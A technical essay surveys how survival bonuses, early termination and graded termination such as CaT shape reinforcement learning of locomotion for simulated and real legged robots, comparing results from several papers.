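*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) describes a deliberately simple learning method. The method makes small random changes to the numbers that define a policy, runs an episode with each change and its opposite, and moves the policy in the directions that scored best. When the reward included a survival bonus, the method found policies that stood still for a thousand steps.

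The simulated Humanoid that Mania and colleagues tested received a bonus of 5 per step. It could score nearly 5,000 by standing for a whole episode, and more than 5,000 if it fell forwards at the end. Earlier papers had used scores of 2,500 and 5,280 to decide whether a learner had succeeded. Mania and colleagues argued that such scores were poor evidence of walking, and used a threshold of 6,000 instead. They also removed the bonus during training, and their best policies then averaged over 11,500 under the standard reward. Some runs still settled into other local optima, in which the Humanoid hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

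In 2020, Reda and colleagues measured the effect of the bonus by training Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step. They used the TD3 algorithm with ten random seeds for each value, and left the bonus out of the test scores to make the results comparable. The default bonus of 1 clearly did best. Without a bonus, the robot learned to fall forwards, and with a bonus of 5 it kept its balance but never took a step.

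The size of the rewards helps explain the last result. In another of the paper's experiments, Walker2D scored about 2,460 with the default bonus, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. If it stayed up throughout, the other reward terms contributed about 1.5 per step. For walking to be better than standing, the robot would then need to stay up for about 70 steps between falls with a bonus of 1, and about 340 with a bonus of 5. A learner can plausibly last 70 steps in clumsy early attempts, but lasting 340 requires a fairly reliable gait.

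Reda and colleagues conclude that a survival bonus is necessary, whereas Mania and colleagues did better without one. Mania and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because their policies were deterministic, so once a policy had found a stable posture, nothing disturbed it. Policies that choose actions partly at random keep moving, and a bonus may help them stay upright while they learn. TD3's policy is also deterministic, but the algorithm adds random noise to its actions during training.

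That can't be the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues also removed the bonus when they trained simulated one-legged, two-legged and humanoid robots, and TD3 still learned to move all three. They used a different simulator and a small termination penalty, so the right bonus seems to depend on the rest of the set-up. Reda and colleagues tested only three bonus values on one simple robot.

The way a policy controls the joints also affects how easily it can stand still. In many benchmark tasks, the policy sets the torque at each joint, so even standing takes continual adjustment. A policy that outputs target joint positions, as HoloMotion-1 does, can stand by outputting the same targets on every step. Reda and colleagues found that using target positions made training more prone to local optima, especially for Walker2D. They avoided the problem by starting episodes from a wider range of joint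 angles for the first 180,000 steps and then returning to the normal starting pose.

Missing information can have a similar effect because it makes it harder to walk without falling. In *Quadruped Locomotion on Non-Rigid Terrain using Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Lee (2021) trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross springy tiles. An episode ended with a penalty of 10 if the robot's body sank too low or pitched by more than 15 degrees, or if anything but a foot touched the ground. When they removed foot speed from the observation, the robot learned to keep its balance without moving forwards.

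Kim and Lee's rewards make termination a reasonable explanation for this failure, although they do not attribute the failure to it. Each action lasts 0.75 seconds, and a robot that stands still can earn up to about 1 per action for its height, heading, low torque and level body. Moving towards the goal adds at most about 0.8, because the body can advance only 8 centimetres per action. At their discount factor of 0.95, termination therefore reduces the robot's return by about 30, so walking is worthwhile only if fewer than about 2.7 per cent of actions end in termination. A robot that can't sense how fast its feet are moving may well trigger termination more often than that.

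### Paying the robot to move

The same problem still occurs in humanoid training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Light-Loco-Parkour*, trained a 90-centimetre humanoid to follow velocity commands over difficult ground. A policy trained from scratch tended to stop in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling. With the ordinary reward for matching the commanded velocity, it never learned to cross them.

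Their list of rewards has no survival bonus, but a stationary robot can still earn a lot. When commanded to walk straight ahead, it earns the full 2.0 per step for not turning and 1.1 for staying upright. Tracking the forward velocity perfectly adds only another 2.0. This term also falls exponentially with the squared error, so a robot that crosses slowly and carefully may earn little more than one that stands still. Random pushes of up to 0.5 metres per second, about every four seconds during training, make every crossing riskier.

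Other projects often solve this with a reward for getting closer to a goal position. Chen, Li and colleagues could not use one because their robot cannot track its global position, so they added a bonus of 1.5 for every step on which the forward speed is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. The robot can then slow to 0.3 times the commanded speed at an obstacle and still receive the full bonus.

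This bonus increases the numerator in the two-gait formula, whereas a survival bonus increases the denominator. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a slow crossing earns nothing extra for tracking. Crossing isn't worth any risk without the bonus, but adding it makes crossing worth a fall risk of up to 1.5/307 per step, which is about 0.5 per cent, or one fall about every four seconds.

For vaulting and climbing, the same project uses a reward that grows as the robot approaches a point just beyond the obstacle. The robot perceives the obstacle directly, so this reward doesn't require a global position. Its purpose is also to keep the robot from stalling in front of the obstacle.

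## How termination decides which states are learned from

The termination rule also affects learning by determining which steps an episode contains, because a policy learns only from those steps. This effect would remain even if the robot lost no reward when an episode ended.

### What fills the training data

Early in training, a two-legged robot falls almost at once. Suppose its policy acts 30 times a second, its episodes last 20 seconds, and it falls after half a second. Without early termination, only 15 of the 600 steps come before the fall, and the robot spends the other 97.5 per cent struggling on the floor. If each fall ends the episode, the same 600 steps hold 40 attempts at staying up. The difference shrinks as the policy improves. Once the robot stays up for 15 seconds, it spends only a quarter of a full-length episode on the floor.

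Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) used this step rate and episode length in *DeepMimic* to train simulated characters to copy recorded human movements, from walking to backflips. An episode ended when a body part such as the torso or head touched the ground. The paper compares the fallen steps to class imbalance in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples and one kind far outnumbers the others. A network trained mostly on fallen states uses much of its capacity to model them. That capacity is largely wasted, because a character that has fallen during a flip can rarely get back to the recorded movement.

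Peng and colleagues then trained policies with and without early termination. They also compared a fixed starting pose with starts at random points in the recorded movement. In the tests, every character started from a fixed state and continued for the full episode even if it fell. The scores below are shares of the maximum possible return.

| Movement | Termination and random starts | Termination, fixed start | Random starts, no termination |
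|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Removing early termination more than halved the score for the three acrobatic movements but made almost no difference to walking, probably because a walking character soon stops falling, so fallen states dominate only the start of its training. Most of the scores come from a single training run, although Peng and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across runs. The scores also don't always show whether a movement failed. The character trained with a fixed start scored 0.730 for the backflip, but it made a small hop backwards and stayed upright instead of turning over in the air.

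It is unclear from the comparison how much of the gain came from better data, because termination also removed the reward for lying down. Without termination, a character could fall over and imitate the movement from the ground. Three quarters of the imitation reward depends on joint orientations and speeds, which a character can partly match on its back. Kobayashi's pendulum experiment gives some reason to doubt that stopping data collection at a failure is always enough. All his learners did this, but with positive rewards the PPO-based learner did far worse when it kept the network's value estimate after a failure than when it set that value to zero.

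### Loose and tight limits

Whether a policy needs the states that termination excludes depends on the task. If the best policy would avoid those states anyway, the constraint is loose, and excluding them reduces the practice needed without changing the behaviour the robot should learn. A tight constraint rules out what would otherwise be the best policy, so termination changes both the training data and which policy is best. The same minimum body height can be loose for a running robot and tight for one that has to crawl under a table.

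Sun and colleagues calculated how much practice termination could save. They measured the cost of learning as regret, which is the return that the best policy would have collected over all training episodes minus the return that the learner actually collected. For a problem with |S| states, |A| actions and episodes of H steps, they use a known worst-case regret of 2H|S||A|. Termination merges all the forbidden states, S_c, into one absorbing state, which leaves |S| − |S_c| + 1 states to learn about. The worst-case regret without termination is therefore larger by a factor of at least

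|S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1)

With 1,000 states, of which 400 are forbidden, the factor is 1,000/601, or about 1.66. With 990 forbidden states, it is about 91. The factor does not include the further saving from terminated episodes being shorter than H steps.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome and that the states are few enough to list in a table. A real robot's states are continuous, and a neural network can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones without visiting each one. Sun and colleagues also assume that the robot can never leave the forbidden states once it enters them, which makes practice there useless by definition and rules out getting up after a fall.

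The factor of 1.66 also compares two worst cases that may come from different problems. The lower bound for learning without termination comes from a problem whose constraint is so loose that every policy satisfies it. The factor therefore doesn't mean that a particular robot would learn 1.66 times faster.

The effect was much larger in the experiments with loose constraints. Sun and colleagues trained Hopper, Walker and Humanoid without a survival bonus, because a robot whose episodes never end early collects the bonus whatever it does. TD3 and their own recurrent version of it learned to move these robots only when a fall ended the episode. As in *DeepMimic*, termination changed both the data and the rewards.

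Some robots, such as HalfCheetah, can learn without a rule that ends the episode when they fall. Reda and colleagues trained HalfCheetah this way with TD3 to an average score of 2,808. They note that HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant are naturally stable after falling to the ground, so both robots soon reach similar states from a wide range of starting poses. Steps spent on the ground are less wasteful for these robots than for a humanoid on its back.

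### Stopping an episode because it has little to teach

*The Courage to Stop* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) selects data in this way only for efficiency. Its method, LEAST (short for "learn to stop"), ends an episode when the learner's estimates suggest that the remaining steps would be poor and familiar. The published algorithm always includes the next state's value in the learning target, so a stop removes no reward and works like a truncation. LEAST is therefore a better test of the effect of data selection than an experiment in which a fall also removes reward.

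At each step, LEAST stops the episode if the estimated value of the current state and action is below a threshold. The threshold is based on the median estimate at the same step of recent episodes, typically the last 150 to 250. LEAST lowers it when the temporal-difference error is unusually large, since a large error means that the learner still has something to learn there. Suppose the median is 100. With a typical error and the usual scaling of 0.5, the threshold is 50, and LEAST stops an episode with an estimate of 40. If the error is twice the typical size, the threshold drops to 25 and the episode continues. When many episodes stop early, LEAST also adds more random noise to the actions, because an unchanged policy might return to the same states.

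Liu and colleagues first tested LEAST in simulated mazes with long dead ends, using SAC and averaging five runs. As the maze grew, the ordinary learner's score dropped to about 60 out of 100, while the score with LEAST stayed nearly constant. With LEAST, the stored data contained a smaller share of steps with both a low value and a small error. Adding noise and adjusting the number of remembered episodes mainly made the results in the largest maze more stable, which suggests that much of the gain came from stopping episodes early.

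LEAST also improved the final scores of TD3, SAC and a third algorithm, REDQ, on four simulated movement tasks. Training converged about 30 per cent faster on a task in which the policy turns an object with a simulated finger, using only camera images. Liu and colleagues had chosen movement tasks that TD3 and SAC handle poorly, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks. With LEAST, scores also tended to vary more between runs.

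Cutting episodes short too early in training can discard useful practice. For the Ant, LEAST reached an average score of 6,836 when it began stopping episodes 750,000 steps into training, but only 5,492 when it began at 250,000 steps. The learner's value estimates are least reliable at the start of training, which probably explains the difference.

LEAST lets an episode continue as long as the estimated return is high, even if the robot is about to strip a gear, so it does not make the robot safer unless the reward penalizes damage.

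### States the policy never practises

If every episode ends at a boundary, the policy gets no practice beyond it and may get little in parts of the region inside. Sun and colleagues call this limited state visitation and illustrate it with an agent that moves at random on a map with lines of lava. The agent visits much of the map when it can cross the lava, but stays close to its starting point when touching the lava ends the episode.

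The test mazes had a side length of 16, and the agent had 32 steps to get from the centre to a goal on the right-hand edge without touching lava. TD3 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs in both the easy and the hard maze. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which build the constraint into the policy update, did little better. CPO succeeded in 4 runs in the easy maze and none in the hard one, and PPO-Lagrangian in 3 and 1. A recurrent version of TD3, which gives both the policy and the value network a summary of the last few states, actions and rewards, succeeded in 10 runs in the easy maze and 8 in the hard one.

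Sun and colleagues do not state whether plain TD3 also trained with termination in this comparison. They imply that it did, because they attribute its poor results to limited state visitation and use the recurrent network as the remedy. If so, the maze results show that termination alone was not enough. If TD3 trained without termination, the comparison changed both termination and the network, so it can't show which mattered.

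A further test supports the first reading. The recurrent version had a much larger advantage over TD3 when the agent always started in the centre than when it started at random places. The agent needs only its position to choose an action, so Sun and colleagues argue that the recurrent network helped by generalising to unfamiliar states rather than by remembering the past. But the recurrent version also beat TD3 in 13 of 16 ordinary benchmark tasks, so part of its advantage may be unrelated to termination.

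Early termination has since become a standard method for learning under constraints. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, list it among the methods with strong results on many safety benchmarks. The detailed results are more mixed in *On-Policy Algorithms*, a benchmark from OmniSafe, a library of safe learning methods. The benchmark combines early termination with ordinary PPO and with a related algorithm, TRPO, and allows each episode a total cost of 25.

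In one group of tasks, a robot earns more reward for running faster but must not exceed a speed limit. Trained with plain PPO, the simulated humanoid scored 9,116 on average, with a constraint cost of 960. With early termination, it obeyed the limit and its constraint cost was zero, but its score fell by nearly a third, to 6,321.

In another group of tasks, a robot must press buttons while avoiding hazards. Early termination produced a cost of exactly 25, with no variation, in seven of the eight combinations of task and algorithm. This suggests that the robot used up its whole allowance in every test episode and the termination rule then stopped it. The low cost came from the rule, and the policy would probably have kept hitting hazards if the episode had continued.

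A strict termination rule can also make a task impossible to learn. Sun and colleagues usually ended an episode at the first cost, even where the task allowed several. They describe an agent that starts inside a ring of cells that incur a cost, is allowed to cross the ring once, and needs to reach a goal outside. If the first crossing ends the episode, the agent never learns what to do on the other side.

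A push can carry a real robot across such a boundary. When the reference stands upright, HoloMotion-1's training episodes end once the robot tilts past about 47 degrees. If someone shoves a robot running this policy to a tilt of 60 degrees, training has not shaped its response to that state. The robot may step in the right direction by chance, or it may thrash.

In 2020, Reda and colleagues measured how badly policies can do in states they have not practised by training robots from a narrow range of starting poses and testing them from a wider one. When joint angles could start anywhere within half of their permitted range, the narrowly trained Walker2D policy scored 199, while a policy trained on these wider starts scored 1,792. HalfCheetah did about as well with either kind of training, even when tested with the full range of joint angles, scoring 2,118 after narrow training and 2,002 after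 wide training. Most of the robots learned more slowly and reached a lower score when trained from wider starts. The experiment varied the starting poses and not the termination rule, so it is indirect evidence about termination boundaries.

A policy trained with early termination can still learn to recover from states inside the termination boundary. Peng and colleagues never pushed their characters during training, but the running character withstood a forward push of 720 newtons for 0.2 seconds, enough to change the speed of a 45-kilogram body by about 3.2 metres per second. The walking character withstood only 240 newtons. Peng and colleagues attribute most of this robustness to random noise in the policy's actions during training, which gave it practice in a range of states near the recorded movement.

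For states on the floor, they trained separate policies to copy recordings of a person getting up. Training episodes for these policies had to start on the ground, so they could not use a rule that ends the episode on torso contact. A selector then chose among eight movements, with probability proportional to e^(V/0.3), where V is the value estimate of each movement's policy, scaled to between −1 and 1. If the get-up policy's estimate is 0.5 and the backflip policy's is −0.9, the selector is about 106 times as likely to choose getting up. The simulated character got up after falls without a hand-written rule to detect them. However, the backflip policy's training episodes had ended at the fall, so its low estimate for a character on the floor was an extrapolation from states just before the fall. To learn recovery within a single policy, a robot needs a termination rule that lets the episode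 continue for some time after a fall.

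## Rules that end episodes too readily, and termination by degree

A humanoid cannot learn to crawl if its episodes end whenever its body comes close to the ground. Zhuang and Zhao (2025), in *Embrace Collisions*, point to six earlier humanoid projects that ended an episode when the robot's base tilted too far or sank too low. Under such a rule, an episode that starts with the robot on its back ends before the robot can try to get up.

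Zhuang and Zhao trained a G1 to get up, move about on the floor and dance, and they replaced the fall rule with a check against target poses. Their policy receives a sequence of these poses, each with a time at which it is due. An episode can end early only at those times, and only if the robot's base is more than 0.5 metres from its target, its orientation is too far off, or its joint angles are off by more than 1.0 radian. HoloMotion-1 makes a similar check at every step, which leaves the robot less freedom in how it moves between poses. Zhuang and Zhao's paper gives the orientation limit as 1.0 radian (about 57 degrees) in one place, but a formula elsewhere, apparently with its inequality reversed, works out at about 106 degrees, so anyone reusing the rule has to choose a limit themselves.

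The margins are wide because some of the targets are physically impossible. Zhuang and Zhao rescaled recordings of people to the size of the robot, and in one recording of a person getting up, the rescaled figure floats above the ground while lying down. A tight height limit would end any episode that used this recording, however well the robot moved.

In simulation, about 94 per cent of attempts at getting up and 98 per cent of the floor movements ran to the end without termination. That was the only criterion for success, so the wide margins inflate these figures. But the real G1 also performed a breakdancing move in which it sat down and got up facing another way. A conventional fall rule would have excluded this move from its training.

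### When some limit is always broken

A rule can also be too strict because it has too many conditions. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *CaT* with Solo-12, a light four-legged robot whose motors should not apply more than 3 newton metres of torque. They wanted the robot to respect more than 60 limits, counting each joint and foot separately. Some protect the machine, such as limits on torque, joint speed, foot impact and contact between the knees and the ground. Others describe a style of walking, with a level body, hips close to their normal angle, and two feet on the ground at a time.

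As a baseline, Chane-Sane and colleagues used a binary rule modelled on the method of Sun and colleagues, in which breaking any limit removes all reward from that step on. Policies trained this way earned zero reward, probably because an untrained robot always breaks some limit. If each of 60 limits held on 95 per cent of steps, independently of the others, all 60 would hold on fewer than 5 per cent of steps. Nearly every action then has a learning target of zero, so training cannot favour a slightly better action over a worse one.

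A similar rule had worked for Sun and colleagues' simulated walkers when only a fall ended an episode. A clumsy policy takes a few steps before it falls, and the rewards from those steps are enough for it to start learning.

### How CaT grades a violation

CaT, short for Constraints as Terminations, replaces the yes-or-no ending with a termination probability δ between 0 and 1. For each limit i, let cᵢ be the constraint violation, which is the amount by which the robot exceeds the limit on that step, or zero if it stays within it. Then

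δ = the largest value, over all limits, of pᵢ × min(cᵢ/mᵢ, 1)

Here pᵢ is a cap that the designer chooses, and mᵢ is a running maximum, which tracks the worst recent violation of that limit. After each batch of training data, the program updates it:

mᵢ ← τmᵢ + (1 − τ) × (largest violation of limit i in the batch)

where τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the maximum changes. Chane-Sane and colleagues found training slightly less stable when they used the latest batch's maximum directly.

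Suppose a joint applies 4 newton metres, 1 over the limit, and the running maximum for torque violations is also 4 newton metres. With a cap of 0.25, δ is 0.25 × 1/4 = 0.0625, and ten such steps in a row reduce the reward that follows to about 52 per cent of its value (0.9375¹⁰). With a cap of 1, δ is 0.25 and the same ten steps reduce it to about 6 per cent.

The running maximum makes the rule stricter as the robot improves. Once training has reduced the worst torque violation from 4 newton metres to 1, an excess of 1 newton metre produces a δ of 0.25 instead of 0.0625. The designer also doesn't have to put newtons, radians and newton metres on a common scale. However, a single outlier can inflate the maximum and make δ negligible for ordinary violations.

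Hard constraints, which cover knee and body collisions and foot impact, have a cap of 1. The other constraints are soft, and their cap rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. A collision is binary, so it gives a δ of 1, but a foot impact slightly over the limit is scaled against the running maximum and can give a smaller δ.

Only a few lines of the training program change. PPO collects its data as usual, and the program then works out δ for every step, multiplies the step's reward by 1 − δ, and puts δ where the termination flag d used to be. The learning target from the earlier sections becomes

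y = (1 − δ)(r + γV(s′))

The paper's algorithm and objective both multiply the reward by 1 − δ, but one sentence in the paper gives the multiplier as δ, which would reward the robot only for steps that break a limit. The program never draws a random number to decide whether to stop, because scaling by the probability gives the same result on average. A violation doesn't reset the simulator either, so the robot continues and can learn to get back within its limits.

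Unlike a fixed penalty, this penalty grows with the expected future reward. A step with a δ of 0.0625 removes 6.25 per cent of the reward still to come, which is 0.6 for an unskilled policy with an expected return of 10 and 6 for a skilled one with an expected return of 100. Violations during exploration therefore lose little reward at first and more as the policy improves. Even under the soft cap, persistent violation greatly reduces the return. At γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, a gait that never exceeds a limit has a return of 100, and one that exceeds the torque limit by 1 newton metre on every step has a return of 13.

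All of this depends on rewards that are never negative, as Chane-Sane and colleagues assume, since a violation would shrink a penalty too.

### What the grading achieved on Solo-12

The first comparison, from 2024, took place in simulation on flat ground, with four training runs per method:

| Method | Average total reward | Time with a joint over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends all reward | 0 | – |
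| CaT with every cap set to 1 | 0 | – |
| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |

The second row shows that varying δ with the size of the violation was not enough on its own, since learning failed completely with every cap at 1. At that cap, an untrained robot whose worst violation is typically half the running maximum would lose half its remaining reward on each step and have 0.1 per cent left after ten steps. With the initial soft cap of 0.05, it would have 78 per cent left.

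N-P3O adds penalties for violations to the policy update and needs extra networks to predict future violations. Chane-Sane and colleagues wrote their own version and had to turn two of the style limits into rewards to make it train reliably, so the comparison doesn't show how well a specialist could make N-P3O perform. But CaT's advantage in avoiding torque violations is large enough that tuning seems unlikely to explain all of it.

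Next, they gave the policy a map of the ground's height and ran it on the real robot. The policies from the four training runs each made ten attempts at each of four obstacles. CaT normally switches the style limits off on rough ground, but another version kept them on everywhere.

| Obstacle | Style limits always on | CaT, speed as a reward | CaT, speed as a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, facing forwards | 50.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
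| Stairs, sideways | 40.0% | 42.5% | 85.0% |
| Slope | 30.0% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Platform about as high as the robot's base | 17.5% | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Average success | 34.4% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
| Average time over the torque limit | 3.7% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

One style limit restricts the body's tilt to 0.1 radian, or about 6 degrees. A robot must tilt further than that to climb a platform as high as its own body, so every such climb reduces its future reward. This version also spent the most time over the torque limit, so the extra strictness didn't protect the motors.

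A different problem arose on the sideways stairs, which the robot often would not step onto when speed was a reward. The height map shows less of the stairs from that direction, so crossing is riskier, and a robot that stops breaks none of its limits. In the other version, a speed that differs from the command by more than 0.2 metres per second counts as a violation, so standing still also reduces future reward. The success rate doubled, and the share of time spent over the torque limit on this obstacle rose from 0.3 to 1.8 per cent.

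Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the second version was more likely to try unsafe movements to meet the speed limit. The formula for δ may contribute to this because it uses only the largest term. If a robot is already well below the commanded speed, a torque violation with a smaller term does not increase δ.

### Which limits belong in the rule

Later work kept the grading and changed the list of limits. *SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) trained the same robot to climb, leap and crawl using images from a depth camera. To keep the reward from going negative, it added a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and clipped the total at zero. It also replaced each violation with its square root, which makes extreme values less dominant. With a cap of 0.25, if a rare torque spike pushes the running maximum to 100 newton metres, an excess of 1 newton metre gives a δ of 0.0025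 under the original formula and 0.025 with square roots.

*SoloParkour* trains its camera-based policy from stored data. The running maximum and the caps keep changing, so a δ calculated when the robot took a step would soon be out of date, a problem PPO doesn't have. The program stores the violations instead and recalculates δ each time it trains on that step.

On the real robot, two trained policies each made ten attempts at every obstacle. They succeeded in 85 per cent of climbs onto a 40-centimetre step, about one and a half times the robot's standing height, 70 per cent of leaps over a 35-centimetre gap, and every crawl under an obstacle. When the second stage of training ran without CaT, the simulated robot got further through the terrain, but violations rose so much that Chane-Sane and colleagues considered the policies unsuitable for real hardware. The limits covered the motors, but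 neither the simulator nor the termination rule included battery current, so the robot probably exceeded the battery's current limit during the trials and damaged the battery.

Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, asked whether style belongs among the limits. They trained Unitree's four-legged Go2 in simulation and used CaT to limit torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, abrupt changes of action, and body tilt. Some versions also limited how long each foot stayed in the air and how many feet touched the ground. In others, they subtracted the mechanical power used from the reward.

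All the versions below received a map of the terrain. The terrain level is the average difficulty reached in training, and cost of transport is energy divided by weight and distance. The last column is for the limit and joint with the most violations.

| Version | Terrain level | Cost of transport | Steps over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaT limits only | 3.72 | 1.18 | 0.86% |
| CaT limits and gait rules | 3.33 | 0.94 | 0.66% |
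| CaT limits, gait rules on flat ground only | 3.23 | 1.10 | 0.9% |
| CaT limits and energy cost | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.50% |
| CaT limits, energy cost and gait rules | 2.65 | 0.43 | 0.9% |
| Energy cost, limits as reward penalties | 3.01 | 0.34 | 1.9% |
| Energy cost, no limits | 2.5 | 1.53 | 53.4% |
| Conventional reward with many terms | 3.0 | 0.64 | 13.3% |

Adding the gait rules lowered the terrain level both with and without the energy cost, consistent with the earlier finding that style limits can hinder robots on difficult ground. However, switching the gait rules off on rough terrain made no useful difference here (3.23 against 3.33), whereas a similar change had greatly improved the results on Solo-12. The Solo-12 experiment also switched off the limits on body tilt and hip angle, while Kordos and colleagues switched off only the gait rules and left the tilt limit on. Solo-12 also faced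 a platform as high as its own body.

The table also compares graded termination with plain penalties. The penalty version subtracted a multiple of each violation from the reward. It exceeded the torque limit of 20 newton metres about 15 times as often as the matching CaT version, and by as much as 37.8 newton metres. Kordos and colleagues tried three penalty weights, each shared by all the limits, and only one produced a stable trot. A separate weight for each limit might have done better, but would have required the tuning that CaT is meant to avoid.

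Their own reward can still go negative. Perfect tracking earns 1.5 per step, and the energy term at full strength subtracts 0.008 per watt, so as the formula is written, a power burst above about 188 watts makes the step's reward negative. A violation on that step would then reduce the loss. The low violation rates suggest that this seldom mattered.

Two policies trained under the same termination rule performed differently on a real Go2, on a course with steps of 10 and 20 centimetres followed by a ramp. The policy with the energy cost succeeded in four of five attempts and was over a limit 1.2 per cent of the time. The policy trained with the limits alone failed all five attempts and was over a limit 14 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent in simulation. Its bounding gait had no foot on the ground for about a quarter of the time, and in a later simulation a delay of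 20 milliseconds in the commands was enough to upset it.

### What graded termination optimises

CaT began as a practical method. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) works out what problem such a method solves.

Their argument starts by treating the discount factor as a lottery that picks one step of the robot's life. Each step has a probability of 1 − γ of being picked if no earlier step was. The expected reward at the picked step is the ordinary discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ. They then add a second lottery, which the robot has a probability of 1 − δ of passing at each step. The robot collects the reward at the picked step only if it has passed the second lottery every time so far. Maximising the graded return is the same as maximising this expected reward.

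The survival probability, S, is the chance of still being in the game at the picked step. At γ = 0.99, S is 1 for a policy that never exceeds a limit and 0.13 for the policy that exceeds the torque limit slightly on every step, with a δ of 0.0625. A designer can require S to be at least ρ. The standard way to enforce such a requirement is to add S to the objective with a weight η, and Milosevic and colleagues show that this amounts to adding the constant η to the reward on every step.

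This constant works like a survival bonus, because a policy collects it only while it survives. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step adds 100 to the discounted return of a policy that stays within its limits and 13 to that of a policy that always exceeds the torque limit. If the first policy earns 1 per step without the bonus, the second needs 7.7 per step to be preferred. When both receive the bonus, the second needs 14.3 per step before the bonus is added. The bonus in *SoloParkour* therefore gave the limits more weight as well as keeping the reward positive.

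The same reasoning applies to rewards based on effort. If effort lies between 0 and 1 and the reward is 1 minus effort, the 1 acts as a survival bonus. Without it, the reward would never be above zero, and the policy could gain by breaking its limits.

Milosevic and colleagues tested this on three simulated human bodies driven by 18, 22 and 90 muscles. The reward was 1 minus effort, and the limits covered walking speed, joint torque, muscle use, and a ground force of 1.3 times body weight. They calculated the continuation probability as

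1 − δ = e^(−λ × sum of violations)

where λ sets the strictness. Unlike CaT's formula, this one counts every violation and not just the worst. The limits also carried the task here, because without them the policy with the least effort would not walk at all.

They compared graded termination with Effort Weight Adaptation, an older method that adjusts the weight of the effort penalty during training. They scored each method by the share of the walking cycle in which the simulated body stayed within one standard deviation of recorded human movement. The two methods' best scores were within two percentage points of each other on all three bodies. On the 90-muscle body, graded termination reached its best score after 21 million steps and Effort Weight Adaptation after 90 million. These step counts are a rough guide to speed, because each method had only three runs and the counts depend on the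 best point picked from each curve. Graded termination's training curves were also visibly smoother.

Many learning algorithms add a term that keeps the policy close to a reference or somewhat random. When δ is above zero, the designer has to decide whether this term fades along with the reward. Milosevic and colleagues derived an algorithm for each option. The muscle results above come from the version in which the term continues. When it faded, successful runs on the smallest body matched human walking even better, at nearly 90 per cent, but results varied more between runs.

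### Limits per step and budgets over time

A torque limit applies separately at every step, whereas a budget limits a total, such as fuel used or exposure to a hazard. The usual theory of constrained reinforcement learning requires the expected discounted total cost to stay below a budget d, a requirement that graded termination cannot in general enforce.

A budget constrains the average of G, the total cost up to the picked step, whereas with the exponential formula the survival probability is the average of e^(−λG). Suppose λ = 0.1 and compare two policies. Under the first, the total is always 10, so the survival probability is e^(−1), or 36.8 per cent. Under the second, the total is zero in 36.8 per cent of cases and 1,000 in the rest, which gives practically the same survival probability but an average cost of 632. Raising the 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies that average by ten but barely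 changes the survival probability, because a total of 1,000 already removes nearly all the future reward.

A budget also requires the designer to include the running total of costs in the state. A robot that has used 24 of its 25 permitted collisions should act differently from one that has used none, but δ depends only on the current state and action. Sun and colleagues' original rule uses such a total and ends the episode when it passes C.

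The two kinds of constraint are equivalent in the special case where G follows an exponential distribution with average τ. The survival probability is then 1/(1 + λτ), so setting a minimum survival probability also sets a maximum average cost. For λ = 0.1 and a maximum average cost of 25, the minimum survival probability is about 29 per cent.

Milosevic and colleagues checked this on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks, with a cost budget of 25. The distribution came closest to the special case for the Ant and HalfCheetah robots. In CarButton, where a car has to press buttons among hazards, the distribution did not fit, and a version with a fixed λ either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward. The diagnosis can be wrong. In PointGoal, both graded methods were over budget after a million steps, but one was within budget after three million, with an average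 cost of 23.3. The spread of 11.4 around that average means some runs may still have been over.

### Strict rules that worked, and a foot that stays low

Yes-or-no rules are still in use. *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (Soenessardien, Przystupa and Luck, 2026) uses about ten of them to teach a simulated K1 humanoid to ride a four-wheeled transport board with one foot on the deck and the other pushing. Each rule blocks a way of earning reward without skating. For example, an episode ends if the foot on the board slips by more than 5 centimetres, if both feet are on the deck, if the body twists more than 0.4 radians away from the board, or if the trunk sinks below 0.40 metres.

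In all three training runs, the robot learned to push the board along, averaging 0.27 metres per second. Strict rules probably succeeded here because the robot could satisfy them from the start. Every episode began in a pose the rules allowed, and the policy could already walk. There were also far fewer conditions than on Solo-12, and they limited posture and position rather than joint acceleration, whose limits a policy violates at every step early in training.

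The resulting style is cautious, and the pushing foot barely leaves the ground. The reward terms seem to explain this better than the termination conditions do. None of the conditions limits the height of the pushing foot, but one reward term directly rewards the robot for keeping it low. Soenessardien and colleagues calculate that raising the foot to 10 centimetres reduces the reward from this term by 0.88 per second.

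A second incentive in their design looks much stronger. While the robot is in the pushing stance, it receives a reward of 5 per second plus 15 times its forward speed. The stance requires the free foot to be below 8 centimetres, so at the average speed the robots reached, a robot that lifts its foot higher loses about 9.5 in reward per second.

The terminations may still contribute, since a high swing makes it harder to keep the other foot within 5 centimetres of its place. Soenessardien and colleagues did not remove any reward or condition to test its effect, and they do not claim that the low-foot reward is the only cause. A run without the two stance rewards would be the most informative test.

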